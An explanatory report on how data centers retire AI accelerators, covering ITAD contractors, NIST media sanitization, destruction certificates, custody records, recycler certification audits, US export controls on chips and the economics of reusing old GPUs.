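# Decommissioning and Certified Destruction of AI Accelerators

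## How data centers retire AI accelerators

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's TPU, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Data centers replace them every few years, often while they still work. Operators commonly hire an IT asset disposition (ITAD) contractor to remove the retired equipment, wipe it, and then resell it, take it apart for components or shred it. The contractor keeps records of the work and issues a signed certificate for items it destroys.

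These routines were developed largely for hard drives, because a company retiring a server worries first about its customers' data. They suit accelerators less well. An accelerator holds almost no data once the power is off, but it can still do valuable work for another owner, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. Opinions differ on how to handle retired accelerators. Contractors hold that certified firms and their records are enough. Advocates of reuse think destroying working chips is wasteful. Others, concerned about export controls, would count a retired chip as working until someone independent of the owner and the contractor has watched its destruction.

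### From die to rack

An accelerator does its computing on the die, a piece of silicon a little larger than a postage stamp. The same package contains several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold a model's parameters and intermediate results while the chip runs. The package sits on a module, a replaceable board with its own power circuitry. Lenovo sells the H100 both as a card for a standard expansion slot and as an SXM module, which plugs into a socket on a baseboard supplied with eight modules. Lenovo lists Torx, Phillips and flat-head screwdrivers, a service fixture and fresh thermal material for swapping the modules. A technician can therefore remove an accelerator whole, so a server sent for shredding may no longer contain its accelerators.

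Nvidia's own server for these modules, the DGX H100, is 14 inches tall and weighs up to 130 kg. Its eight accelerators have 640 GB of memory in total and sit in their own tray. The motherboard tray holds two CPUs and 2 TB of system memory. Several such servers share a rack with network switches and power equipment. Newer machines keep much the same layout. Dell's PowerEdge XE9780, for example, holds eight of Nvidia's more recent B200 or B300 modules.

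Disposal depends on which of these parts keep data without power. HBM and ordinary system memory lose their contents, but drives keep theirs. A DGX H100 has two 1.92 TB boot drives and eight 3.84 TB cache drives, or about 34.6 TB in all. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* gives separate replacement procedures for the boot drives, the cache drives and the memory.

Servers also have many smaller stores of persistent data, which manufacturers list in statements of volatility. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a server for A100s, has dozens of entries, including a 32 MB flash chip for boot code, an 8 GB store for the management controller and a security chip that holds encryption keys. User programs cannot write to most of these parts in normal operation. However, the storage-controller card has 8 GB of backup flash that captures the drive cache when the power fails,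 and the cache could contain customer data. The statement omits parts that customers choose as options, and it has no entry for the GPU modules. An accelerator module has a small amount of flash for firmware and settings, but nothing comparable to a drive.

Sanitization, which means making stored data unrecoverable, mostly involves drives. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises most organizations to focus on storage that keeps its contents without power. An operator can follow this advice fully without disabling any accelerators.

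### One rack, step by step

A rack of four DGX H100 servers holds 32 accelerators and 40 drives, and the servers alone weigh about 520 kg. In this example, the operator owns the rack, and the contractor will sell what it can on the operator's behalf.

| Stage | Who owns the equipment | Who holds it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to retire | Operator | Operator | Retirement entry in the asset register |
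| Inventory | Operator | Operator | Equipment list with serial numbers and rack positions |
| Removal of drives | Operator | Operator, with the contractor's technicians on site | Which drive came from which server |
| Transport | Operator | Carrier | Shipping list |
| Intake | Operator | Contractor | Count and condition on arrival |
| Sanitization | Operator | Contractor, or operator if on site | Method and result for each drive |
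| Testing and grading | Operator | Contractor | Test results and grade |
| Disposition | Buyer or recycler, unless the operator redeploys | The same | Sale record, batch weight or certificate of destruction |
| Final report | As after disposition | As after disposition | Contractor's account of outcomes and proceeds |

The first two columns differ under other arrangements. A leasing company may own the rack from the start. A large operator may do most of the work itself and sell only what it does not want, so the buyer takes ownership before any outside contractor has tested the equipment.

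Data centers usually retire accelerators because newer hardware does more work for the same power. Linda Li, chief strategy officer of the ITAD firm Re-Teck, told Electronics360 that at the scale of the largest data centers even small efficiency gains can save millions of dollars. Data centers also retire faulty hardware. Google, for example, removes a component from inventory if it fails a performance test at any point in its life. Josh Humm of the contractor Dynamic Lifecycle Innovations expects some GPU systems to last only 18 to 24 months before replacement, according to Data Center Frontier's *AI Compresses the Data Center Hardware Lifecycle*. Humm adds that a large company can need months to vet a new contractor, so the operator may have to choose one well before it decides what to do with any particular rack. Li recommends planning the hardware's next use before its first deployment,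 according to Vincent (2026) in *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*. Both firms sell these services, so they have a commercial interest in urging operators to plan early.

The next step is an inventory. Sims Lifecycle, another contractor, recommends recording each asset's cabinet and rack slot so that the owner can later trace what happened to it. In Iron Mountain's *The Data Centre ITAD & Decommissioning Process*, the contractor first analyzes the site and then runs software that finds and catalogs the data-bearing devices. The level of detail depends on what the owner requests. If the inventory lists only whole servers, the eight accelerators in a server are tracked under one serial number. Resource Recycling, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that owners increasingly request serialized tracking of retired hardware.

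Technicians then pull the drives, or wipe them in place. Iron Mountain considers it ideal to sanitize all data before anything leaves the building. Humm describes a job in Colorado where Dynamic wiped hard drives and shredded the ones it could not wipe, all at the customer's site. Humm also stresses recording which drives came out of which server, since otherwise the owner cannot establish what happened to each drive. The same precaution would make sense for accelerators removed from their baseboard, though the reason would be the chip's value and capability.

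Equipment can also go missing in transit. Microsoft lets only authorized personnel move assets, uses locks and tamper-proof seals, and requires a check of the load against the inventory. AI systems are harder to move than older servers. Some weigh 5,000 to 6,000 pounds, according to Humm, and liquid cooling adds plumbing that a crew has to disconnect. Humm considers handoffs between companies the main risk. A server may pass through as many as six separate firms: an on-site crew, a carrier, a processor, a refurbisher, a reseller and finally a recycler. Any company that receives equipment or scrap from a contractor is a downstream vendor, and the original owner may never have dealt with it directly.

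At intake, the contractor counts what has arrived and compares it with the shipping list. *Inside HPE Erskine* (Martins, 2026) reports on a visit to a Scottish facility where Hewlett Packard Enterprise handles 150 pallets and some 8,000 to 9,000 assets a day. Of the assets returned there, 56% arrive at the end of a lease. Re-Teck uses cameras and image recognition to identify a device's model, configuration and cosmetic grade in seconds, which is enough to sort a pallet but not to identify each individual unit.

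Any data still on the drives now has to go. NIST circulated its current guidelines as a draft in July 2025, and Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) published the final version that September. The draft distinguishes three methods:

- Clear: overwrite or reset the storage through its normal interface, which protects against simple attempts at recovery.
- Purge: make recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, while leaving the device potentially reusable.
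- Destroy: make recovery equally infeasible and leave the device unable to store data again.

One way to purge a drive is cryptographic erasure. The drive encrypts everything it stores, and the operator deletes the key, which leaves only unreadable ciphertext. Deleting the key typically takes a fraction of a second. The method is unsafe if sensitive data was on the drive before encryption began, or if a copy of the key survives elsewhere. It is available for the cache drives in a DGX H100, which are self-encrypting. Pescitelli (2025), in *The future of media sanitization at Google*, announced that Google would start moving to cryptographic erasure in November 2025, after nearly two decades of overwriting. Google had previously destroyed every drive that failed verification after overwriting, and now expects to reuse more drives.

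NIST defines all three methods by what happens to data, not by whether a processor can still compute. That is reasonable in a document about confidentiality, but it makes the document a poor guide to disabling an accelerator.

Once the data is gone, the contractor tests the equipment to see what works. Humm says that reading part numbers is not enough for equipment that will be resold, and that its processors, memory and other components must be tested. Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (2025) describes holding harvested components to the same quality and functional standards as new ones. The contractor then grades each item, which helps determine its price and what to do with it. Iron Mountain also resets firmware to factory settings before sale.

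### What can happen to a retired accelerator

Disposition means what finally happens to a retired item. In redeployment, the same owner uses the equipment elsewhere. Google ranks this ahead of outside sale, according to Resource Recycling (2026), and Microsoft repairs active servers with parts from retired ones. In resale, the equipment goes to a new owner in working order. Microsoft auctions harvested components in lots to approved ITAD companies through an online platform. Some of its contracts with manufacturers forbid resale of certain parts until warranty support expires, so it holds those parts for later or recycles them. Donation is like resale, except that the new owner gets the equipment for free. Microsoft (2025) gives some servers to schools and technician-training facilities.

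Parts harvesting means removing working components for sale or repair. Google harvested about 8.8 million components in 2024 for reuse or resale, and Microsoft reports reusing over 3.2 million in its 2024 fiscal year. Those figures cover components of every kind, and more than 3 million of Google's were hard drives, so they don't show how many were accelerators.

Recycling recovers materials, usually after someone has sorted the parts by composition and sent them to a specialist. Destruction makes the item permanently unusable. Recycling often includes destruction, because recyclers normally shred a circuit board before recovering its metals. Until then, a board sent for recycling may still carry a working chip.

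Parts of a single server can be retired in several of these ways. The contractor might resell the accelerators and memory, shred two failed drives and send the chassis for scrap. Saying "we recycled the server" would then be misleading, because although most of its weight was recycled, most of its value was in the parts that were resold.

The final report is where the owner learns the outcome. Humm thinks customers should expect a detailed breakdown, with separate lines for whole systems, processors, memory, storage and recycling. Reports for environmental purposes can be much coarser. Microsoft calculates its reuse and recycling rate by weight, from figures that its downstream vendors supply for each batch:

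rate = (kg reused + kg recycled × recycling efficiency) ÷ total kg disposed of

If a vendor receives 1,000 kg, reuses 300 kg and recycles the other 700 kg at 90% efficiency, the combined reuse and recycling rate is 93%. Microsoft checks for outliers and reconciles them with the vendors. But the rate is calculated by weight, so a kilogram of accelerators counts the same as a kilogram of sheet steel, and the rate can't be used to determine what happened to a particular H100.

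### Certificates and custody records

A certificate of destruction is a contractor's signed statement of which items it destroyed, how, and when. Contractors commonly offer one as part of their service. Iron Mountain, for example, issues a certificate for each failed drive it shreds. Many contractors also hold certifications for their own working practices.

NIST recommends a certificate of media disposition for each piece of sanitized storage. The person completing it should enter the manufacturer, model and serial number; the sanitization method and technique; the tool and its version; how they verified the result; and the destination, if known. They should also add their name, position, contact details, location, the date and their signature. A drive that still works can have such a certificate, so the word "certificate" alone is ambiguous, and a reader has to check the method to learn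 whether the storage was physically destroyed.

NIST also ties the amount of paperwork to the sensitivity of the data, and lets an organization skip certificates for large numbers of items whose data has very low confidentiality. In the rack of four servers, the 40 drives might each get a certificate, but the 32 accelerators, which kept almost no customer data, might get none unless the owner asked for them.

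A government may also want to know where those 32 went. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the strongest accelerators to China, and for a long time it presumed that applications would be denied. The requirement depends on a chip's performance, so it applies to used chips as well as new ones. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, moved some chips to case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limits as a total processing performance below 21,000, a measure that combines the speed of calculation with the length of the numbers involved, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Chips up to roughly Nvidia's H200 meet these limits, including the older H100. The January rule covered only direct exports from the United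 States to users in China and Macau, and its conditions included a test of the chips by an independent US laboratory before each shipment. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips going there from third countries. Retired chips with incomplete records are one possible source of diversion, which is the movement of controlled chips to a user or country for which nobody has obtained the required licence.

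Ruling that out for a given chip would require its custody record, the list of who has held it from manufacture to its last known state. Companies already keep parts of this record. Google uses bar codes and asset tags to track equipment within its data centers from acquisition to destruction, and contractors keep a chain of custody from the moment they collect the equipment. But each company's record ends where its own responsibility ends. When Iron Mountain sells an asset, it notifies the client, passes on the proceeds and completes the chain of custody. That is a sensible place to stop for the client, but the accelerator has only changed hands. Iron Mountain also removes asset tags from racks and servers before disassembly and recycling, to protect the client's data and prevent later misidentification. This removes one way of matching the equipment to the client's list.

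An entry would close a chip's custody record if it justified no longer looking for the chip. "Sold to a broker" is not enough because it only identifies the next holder to ask, and "recycled, 600 kg of mixed boards" is not enough because the chip may not have been in the batch. An entry recording the destruction of that particular chip would be enough if it was credible and someone could still read an identifier when the chip was broken.

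Accurate destruction certificates do not prove that every accelerator was destroyed if nobody tracked the chips earlier. NIST notes that when tracking of storage media fails before the sanitization site, the records there can show that certain items were sanitized, but not that all of them were. If 32 accelerators leave the rack and 30 reach the shredder, the contractor could issue 30 accurate certificates, and the owner would discover the two missing chips only by checking the count against the original inventory.

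## The case for relying on certified contractors and their records

An ITAD contractor would probably treat the two missing chips as an inventory problem, which companies have long experience handling. The owner counts the equipment before it leaves, the contractor counts it again on arrival, and someone looks into any difference. Defenders of the present system think that such routines, backed by outside audits of contractors' compliance, make disposal trustworthy without an inspector at every shredder.

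### Why contractors think the system is enough

Contractors have commercial reasons to behave well. Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI), the nonprofit that runs the R2 certification for electronics recyclers, describes its checks on certified downstream vendors as "streamlined" and those on uncertified vendors as "much more comprehensive", according to the trade publication Recycling Today. A firm that loses its certificate therefore becomes harder to work with, even for customers who never look at its procedures.

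Serial numbers make the records checkable. If a drive that a contractor certified as destroyed turns up for sale a year later, the owner has a signed document with the serial number, the method and the name of the person responsible. *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, by the erasure software vendor BitRaser, describes the certificate as pivotal in data breach lawsuits. BitRaser is writing about owners who need to defend themselves, but the certificate could also be used against a contractor who lied.

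Contracts and insurance cover some of what goes wrong even with a certified contractor. NIST regards storage sent out for maintenance as still under the owner's control if the contract specifically protects the confidentiality of the data. *The e-Stewards Standard for Ethical and Responsible Reuse, Recycling, and Disposition* (2022), from the Basel Action Network, has sections on insurance, site closure plans and setting aside money to carry them out. If a contractor meets such requirements, the owner is less exposed to its bankruptcy.

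Having inspectors check every asset instead would also take a lot of labor. The Hewlett Packard Enterprise facility in Erskine handles at least 8,000 assets a day. At two minutes per asset, inspections would fill more than 30 eight-hour shifts every day. This argument is weaker for a rule limited to AI accelerators, which are a small part of what such a facility receives.

Customers who once accepted a certificate without asking which standard it followed have also begun to specify one, even though no new law requires it. *ITAD is moving past its adolescent phase* (Daoud, 2026) cites a survey by the contractor Sage Sustainable Electronics in which adoption of NIST's guidelines as an erasure standard rose from 34% to 52% in one year.

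### NIST's guidelines and IEEE 2883

NIST published Revision 2 of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) in September 2025. Federal agencies follow the guidelines under US information security law, and private companies usually adopt them by policy or contract. NIST does not certify contractors. All Green Recycling's *NIST SP 800-88 Rev. 2*, for example, describes the company's processes only as "operationally aligned" with the three methods of clear, purge and destroy.

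The 2014 version had appendices with instructions for specific kinds of device. Revision 2 drops nearly all of these instructions but keeps the guidance on cryptographic erasure. NIST instead recommends IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard that the organization has approved. IEEE 2883, first published in 2022, is an engineering standard for sanitizing storage. An owner uses NIST's guidelines to decide how thoroughly to remove data, and IEEE 2883 to find a technique that does this on a particular type of drive.

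Overwriting suits a magnetic disk, but a flash drive keeps spare capacity that its user cannot address. In NIST's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage but makes only 900 GB available, so overwriting everything the user can reach may leave old data in the other 124 GB. A command built into the drive can erase the hidden part too, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly.

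The choice of method depends on how confidential the data is and where the device is going. According to Connolly's summary of the final NIST text, *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, purge is preferable to clear whenever it is possible. Purge is suitable for data of any sensitivity if the device will stay within the organization, and for data of low or moderate sensitivity if it will leave. NIST advises destroying devices that hold highly sensitive data and will leave the organization. Connolly writes for Blancco, which sells erasure software and so benefits when owners wipe drives instead of shredding them. In Blancco's 2026 survey, over 30% of enterprises had a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed devices that still contained data.

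Destroying data physically is harder than it sounds. NIST's draft warns that bending, cutting or shooting a hole through a drive may leave portions that a laboratory can read. It advises against shredding and pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data, because these techniques may fail on modern storage, which is very dense and contains some very hard materials. The final version also no longer accepts degaussing, which scrambles a disk with a strong magnetic field, as a way to destroy it. A fragment of a flash chip may still hold someone's records, but these concerns don't apply well to accelerators because a fragment of a die can't train a model.

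Two checks follow sanitization: verification and validation. Verification establishes whether the technique ran to completion. The technician verifies a software erasure by looking at the tool's completion status and any errors, and a shredded drive by inspecting the remains. NIST does not think it necessary to read back samples of the drive's contents unless the organization requires it. Validation is the decision about whether the data is gone. One of NIST's examples is a shredder that works normally but leaves pieces of an optical disc 50% larger than the organization accepts. The shredding passes verification but fails validation, so the organization has to repeat the job with another technique or a stronger method.

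### A sample certificate for one server

NIST recommends a certificate for each piece of storage, but software can cover a whole server in one document. The sample certificate for Oracle's Secure Eraser tool gives the chassis number, start and end times a little over two minutes apart, and a table of each component's type, model, serial number, size, erasure level and status. The fictional certificate below uses a similar layout with the Revision 2 fields that BitRaser lists. It covers a DGX H100 with eight accelerators and ten drives, including a failed cache drive.

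| Field | Entry | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model, serial number | Ten drives, each on its own line | Hardware (the drives) |
| Property number | Operator's asset tag for each drive | Hardware (the drives) |
| Media type and source | Flash; DGX H100, chassis C-2208 | Hardware (the drives and their server) |
| Condition | Nine operational, one damaged | Hardware (the drives) |
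| Classification | Moderate confidentiality | Data |
| Sanitization method | Purge for nine drives, destroy for one | Data; also hardware for the destroyed drive |
| Technique | Cryptographic erasure for seven cache drives, block erasure for two boot drives, disintegration for the failed drive | Data; also hardware for the destroyed drive |
| Tool and version | Erasure software 4.2; disintegrator, unit 3 | Data |
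| Verification | Nine commands completed without error; technician inspected the fragments | Data |
| Validation | Accepted | Data |
| Destination | Nine drives to resale, fragments to a recycler | Hardware (the drives) |
| Person responsible | Name, title, contact details, place, date, signature | Accountability |
| Concurrence | Second signature | Accountability |

The certificate's hardware fields identify which drives held the data, and its "condition" field refers to storage. It does not list the eight H100 modules, so the contractor could resell all of them and the certificate would still be complete and accurate.

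The form could easily include eight more lines for the modules, since each has a manufacturer, a model and a serial number, but its method column would not show whether the chips were destroyed. An H100's memory empties when a technician unplugs it, leaving no customer data to purge, so a contractor could fill in that line truthfully for a chip that still works. To record an accelerator's destruction, the certificate would need entries for whether the die itself broke, what broke it, and how anyone matched the fragments to the serial number.

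Physical destruction also gives up one of the best features of modern certificates, which is that erasure software reads most of the details from the drive and fills in the form automatically. BitRaser explains that with destruction, the organization or its contractor has to enter all the details. A certificate for a shredded accelerator would therefore normally rely on what an employee typed or scanned, with no log from the chip to check it against.

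### What the certification schemes check

R2v3, e-Stewards and NAID AAA are prominent certification schemes among US contractors. In each, an outside auditor checks the contractor's work against a published standard.

SERI's *Summary of R2v3 Requirements* (2021) lists core requirements from the third version of SERI's standard, which apply to every certified facility from the moment equipment enters its control. Core 5, on tracking, requires a facility to keep detailed records of its transactions and produce one summary of what came in and another of what went out. According to SERI's *An Auditor Guide to Incoming & Outgoing Transaction Sheets*, an auditor starts with the two summaries, selects shipments from them and compares the records with the standard's requirements. This should be a good way to notice that 32 accelerators arrived and 30 left, provided the facility recorded each accelerator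 rather than just the four servers containing them.

An R2v3 certificate lasts three years. According to the consultancy The R2 Consultant, auditors return annually for a smaller surveillance audit, in which they check that the facility has corrected earlier problems and sample some of the requirements. SERI tested remote audits during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its *Understanding R2v3 Remote Surveillance Audits* says that one surveillance audit in each cycle may now be remote. Remote auditors can study records just as well, but they depend on the facility to show them the shop floor. SERI has also carried out spot audits with little or no notice. An undated podcast description on Podchaser says these take up to half a day and include a facility walk-through and employee interviews. They were more consultative than disciplinary, and SERI may have changed the program since.

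Certified facilities must also make sure that each downstream vendor either has R2v3 certification or meets the requirements in the standard's Appendix A, according to NSF, a certification body. Vendors that test and repair equipment, or broker it, need a certified quality management system. The rules are stricter where data is involved. An uncertified vendor that sanitizes data by any method other than smelting or incineration needs a yearly audit by an independent auditor with approved training, according to SERI's *Data Sanitization Audits for Downstream Vendors*. SERI says even a certified facility needs an additional data qualification before it can take storage devices from another R2 facility for further processing. SERI assures customers that their equipment will go through a "pre-qualified and audited chain" of vendors.

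R2v3 sets its own rules for sanitizing data and no longer relies on NIST's guidelines or on NAID. An R2v3 certificate therefore doesn't by itself show that a contractor follows NIST SP 800-88, and a customer who also wants SP 800-88 compliance should ask for it.

The e-Stewards certification was created by the Basel Action Network, which campaigns against the dumping of hazardous waste in poorer countries. It dates from 2009 and was meant mainly to bring electronics recyclers into line with the Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste. A company must certify all its recycling and refurbishment sites in a country, so it can't win business with one good facility and send the work to a worse one. It also needs an environmental management certificate (ISO 14001 or its recycling-industry equivalent, RIOS) and, since July 2022, NAID AAA certification for data security.

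e-Stewards has the more aggressive checks. The Basel Action Network carries out random inspections without notice and puts GPS trackers in equipment. Recycling Today's *e-Stewards updates Ethical Electronics Recycling and Refurbishment Standard* describes the trackers as a way to sample where equipment goes after it passes through a certified facility. They are valuable because the evidence doesn't come from the contractor's own paperwork.

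NAID AAA certification covers the destruction of data on paper and electronic media. The National Association for Information Destruction created it, and the association's successor, i-SIGMA, now runs it. Auditors make scheduled and surprise visits to check things such as employee screening, building access and the handling of material before destruction. Because the standard is about protecting clients' information, it has little bearing on what happens to a working processor that holds none.

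| | R2v3 | e-Stewards | NAID AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | SERI, a nonprofit | Basel Action Network, a nonprofit | i-SIGMA, a trade association |
| Main concerns | Reuse, recycling, data security, worker safety | Hazardous waste, exports, data security, labor | Secure destruction of information |
| Regular audits | Yearly within a three-year cycle; one may be remote | Yearly | Scheduled audits |
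| Visits without notice | Spot audits, at least in the past | Random inspections, plus GPS trackers | Surprise audits |
| Downstream vendors | Certified, or qualified under Appendix A | Due diligence, with a chart of where material goes; controls follow toxic materials to final disposal | Concerned with custody until the information is destroyed |
| Exports | Auditors assess compliance with export law | Prevents exports of toxic waste to developing countries | No general rules for equipment |
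| Loss of certification | Suspension if a required supporting certificate lapses; withdrawal if the problem lasts over six months | Suspension for egregious violations | The association can withdraw it |

Paperwork problems, as well as misconduct, can lead to suspension under R2v3. Facilities need separate certificates for quality, environmental management, and health and safety. The certification body PJR (2025) says it suspends an R2v3 certificate if one of these expires or loses its accreditation. The facility then has at most six months to fix the problem before it loses the R2v3 certificate. Under e-Stewards, the Basel Action Network, which runs the trackers, has a "critical non-conformity" policy for the worst offenders, so it can also act on what it finds.

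### What an audit is likely to find

An audit based on samples is good at finding bad habits and poor at finding rare events. If a share *b* of a facility's shipments break the rules and an auditor picks *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one bad shipment is in the sample is about

1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ

Suppose a facility sends out 1,000 shipments a year and an auditor examines 20 at random. If 200 of the shipments were handled in violation of the rules, the auditor has about a 99% chance of selecting at least one of them. If only five were, the chance is about 10%, rising to about 26% over three yearly audits. The auditor must still recognize the problem from the records. Auditors can improve these odds by choosing suspicious shipments, and SERI's guide encourages them to think about which ones to pick, but a dishonest contractor can make its bad shipments look ordinary.

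Relying on certified contractors and their records is often acceptable for hazardous waste and ordinary office equipment. The harm from bad recycling mostly comes from volume, and an audit would probably catch a contractor that dumps a large part of its scrap. But a single pallet of accelerators can hold a great deal of computing power. The 32 modules from one rack could be diverted in one shipment out of a thousand, which an audit might miss.

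Another common objection is that a contractor chooses and pays the certification body that audits it. Under e-Stewards, accreditation bodies supervise the certification bodies according to international standards, and the Basel Action Network oversees the whole system. This makes auditors less likely to favor the contractors who pay them, but the supervisors mostly review audits and seldom inspect the equipment. Despite this supervision, investigators have named certified firms in export cases, and some certificates have turned out to be wrong.

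### Applying the rules to accelerators

The system does quite well at its main purposes, which are to keep customers' data from leaking and toxic material from harming people. But a contractor can achieve both while leaving every accelerator working.

The H100's main memory loses its contents without power, so confidentiality doesn't require destroying it. The module's flash holds only firmware and settings. NIST's draft exempts unclassified storage from sanitization if it has never been part of a classified system and holds no personal or official-use-only information, and an ordinary accelerator's firmware would often qualify. A cautious owner could reset the firmware and sell the module.

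The environmental rules also favor reuse. e-Stewards encourages contractors to move up the waste hierarchy, which ranks reuse above recycling, except with materials too toxic to put back into circulation. A two-year-old H100 that passes its tests is a nearly ideal candidate for reuse. Shredding it would protect no data and would create scrap that someone has to process safely.

None of this is an oversight by the people who wrote the standards. SERI published its summary of R2v3 in 2021 and the Basel Action Network published e-Stewards 4.1 in February 2022, before the United States introduced its restrictions on accelerators in October 2022. NIST's guidelines are more recent, but they concern confidentiality. The draft includes hard drives, memory chips, phones and networking devices among the things that store information, but has no separate instructions for AI accelerators. According to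 Compliance Standards, a research firm whose founder wrote *$60 billion in AI servers will create an ITAD challenge* (Daoud, 2026), existing frameworks for destroying data were not designed for GPU architectures or the storage of AI models. The firm expects large numbers of AI servers from the 2025–2027 building boom to reach the end of their lives around 2029 to 2031, which leaves the industry a few years to write new procedures.

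Export controls enter the standards indirectly, because certified contractors have to obey the law. R2 auditors assess compliance with applicable export regulations, and e-Stewards applies in addition to all legal requirements. A contractor that sent H100s to China without the necessary licence would therefore violate its certification as well as US law. But a general duty to obey the law does little to help an auditor detect the violation. The auditor would need to know which chips were in the shipment, how their performance compares with the licensing limits, and who the final user was. An entry for "40 tested GPU boards" in a summary of outgoing shipments doesn't provide that information.

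Under the environmental rules, proof that a device works helps to show that the exporter is selling a usable product and not dumping waste. e-Stewards has separate shipping declarations for equipment that needs repair and for equipment that is fully functional. Under the chip controls, however, a working accelerator is the concern. An exporter could have flawless test results for every module in a shipment, satisfy the environmental reviewer, and still lack a licence it needs.

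### Contracting for more

The industry reasonably replies that the standards are a minimum and that customers can buy more. Data Destruction Inc. promises in *NIST SP 800-88 r2* that each of its certificates will identify the NIST category and section applied. According to Daoud, some contractors have begun to treat AI hardware as a separate line of business, and accelerators differ from ordinary servers in resale value, data and the markets they go to.

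An owner that wanted its accelerators destroyed could write a fairly strict contract using services that already exist. It could require the contractor to scan every module's serial number on removal and again at the shredder, and to break the die. It could also forbid resale and parts harvesting. Following NIST's idea of validation, it could define in advance what counts as an acceptable result, as some organizations do when they set a maximum size for disc fragments. It could reserve the right to visit without notice and make the contractor pay for any module it can't account for. Under these terms, a contractor that issued a false certificate would lose money as well as damage its reputation.

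This is probably the best argument for the present system, since it requires no new institution. It works well when the owner would suffer from a failure, as with customer data. A bank that loses a drive may face fines and lawsuits, so it has good reason to pay for extra care. But an owner whose old accelerators end up with an unlicensed buyer three sales later may never hear about it. Destruction also means giving up the sale, which has become more expensive. Server resale prices in 2025 were nearly 2.5 times their seven-year average, according to the same Sage report. Owners who choose a strict contract are therefore likely to have an unusual reason, such as a secret chip design or a condition from a government customer.

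In commercial use, "witnessed destruction" can mean that the customer's own employee watches the shredding in person or on video. This protects a customer who distrusts the contractor well. But a government that wants to know whether the chips are gone also has to trust the customer, who may have sold them to save money.

Finally, a contract binds only the companies that sign it. An operator can require its contractor to sell only to approved buyers, and the contractor can impose the same condition on the first buyer. If that buyer sells the modules to a broker anyway, the contractor may have a claim for damages against the buyer, but the modules now belong to a broker who never agreed to the conditions.

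## The case for reusing accelerators instead of destroying them

Refurbishers think brokers who buy used modules are doing something useful, because the modules work, somebody wants them, and the alternative is to shred machines that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Many operators and environmental researchers broadly agree. They object that destruction wastes money, computing power and materials, although the argument about materials is weaker than it first appears.

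### What shredding gives up

Used accelerators are expensive. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the second-hand price of an H100 at about $18,500 and that of an 80 GB A100 at $5,800. At the H100 price, the 32 H100s from the example rack would be worth nearly $600,000.

The accelerators would bring in far less as scrap. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists gold, silver, palladium and tantalum in their circuit boards, along with potentially hazardous materials such as lead solder, cadmium and mercury. Recyclers don't recover all of the valuable metals. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a European waste company that reported reusing or recycling 81% of the mass of the servers it collected. That figure probably reflects bulk materials more than critical raw materials, which recyclers often have to recover by hand at a loss.

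Parts from the rest of the server have become more valuable too. *Server resale values surge in AI-driven markets* (Daoud, 2026) reports that average server resale values rose 417% in 2025 at the contractor Sage Sustainable Electronics' own facilities, and 328% at those of a company it had acquired. The main cause was a shortage of ordinary memory modules. Micron and other manufacturers had moved production toward the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use, so buyers turned to old servers for standard memory. Daoud's firm, Compliance Standards, concludes that harvesting parts now pays much better than bulk shredding, though its conclusion is about PCs.

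This is a good argument against shredding whole servers, but it applies less to accelerators. A technician can unplug a server's system memory modules and sell them, but the accelerators' memory is bonded into the package beside the die, and refurbishers have no practical way to remove it for resale. An owner could therefore sell the system memory, processors and power supplies and still destroy all eight accelerators. The owner would lose the accelerators' resale price, which is probably the largest part of an H100 server's total resale value.

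### How chips move from training to lighter work

Training a large model can take thousands of accelerators working in sync for weeks, and developers want the fastest ones they can get. Inference, or running a finished model to answer queries, is easier to divide into separate jobs, so older chips can do some of them while newer chips do the training. Nvidia and others expect accelerators to move from training to inference and then to general scientific computing. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher, calls this a "value cascade" in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* and doubts that it works at scale.

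Owners can reuse accelerators themselves. The French supercomputer Jean Zay runs its GPUs intensively for five or six years and then moves them to less demanding configurations for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). The study assumes a total life of ten years.

Cao and colleagues tested how much work very old accelerators can still do. They built a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100s, which came out in 2018, using only second-hand parts. It cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 by March 2026. A V100 has only 16 GB of memory, too little for a large model, so the researchers gave each chip one or more of the model's layers. Each chip does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. The server's ordinary processors handle the transfers so that the accelerators can keep computing.

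On a small model with 8 billion parameters, the cluster produced 3.6 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per second as one new B200, and its accelerators cost about a tenth as much. On a model with 70 billion parameters, it produced only 4% of the output of eight B200s. The researchers still calculate that the cluster gave 3.2 times as much output per dollar of hardware, but they compare the price of bare V100s with that of a complete B200 system. Counting the full $22,000 for the cluster shrinks the advantage to about 10%, before including its much higher electricity bill. Used A100s did better and were the cheapest option for the larger model in most of the cases the researchers considered.

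The old hardware was fairly reliable. In a year, the researchers recorded 58 incidents, of which 50 needed only a reset or a software fix. The other eight were hardware failures: five CPUs, two network cards and one of the 128 GPUs. The GPU failure rate was therefore less than 1%, although the researchers had stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones.

The environmental result is less favorable to reuse. Per token, the V100s caused about four times the carbon emissions of a B200 on the small model and about 41 times on the large one. Cleaner electricity greatly reduces these emissions, but even on wind power the V100s emitted more per token, including when the researchers excluded emissions from manufacturing the V100s.

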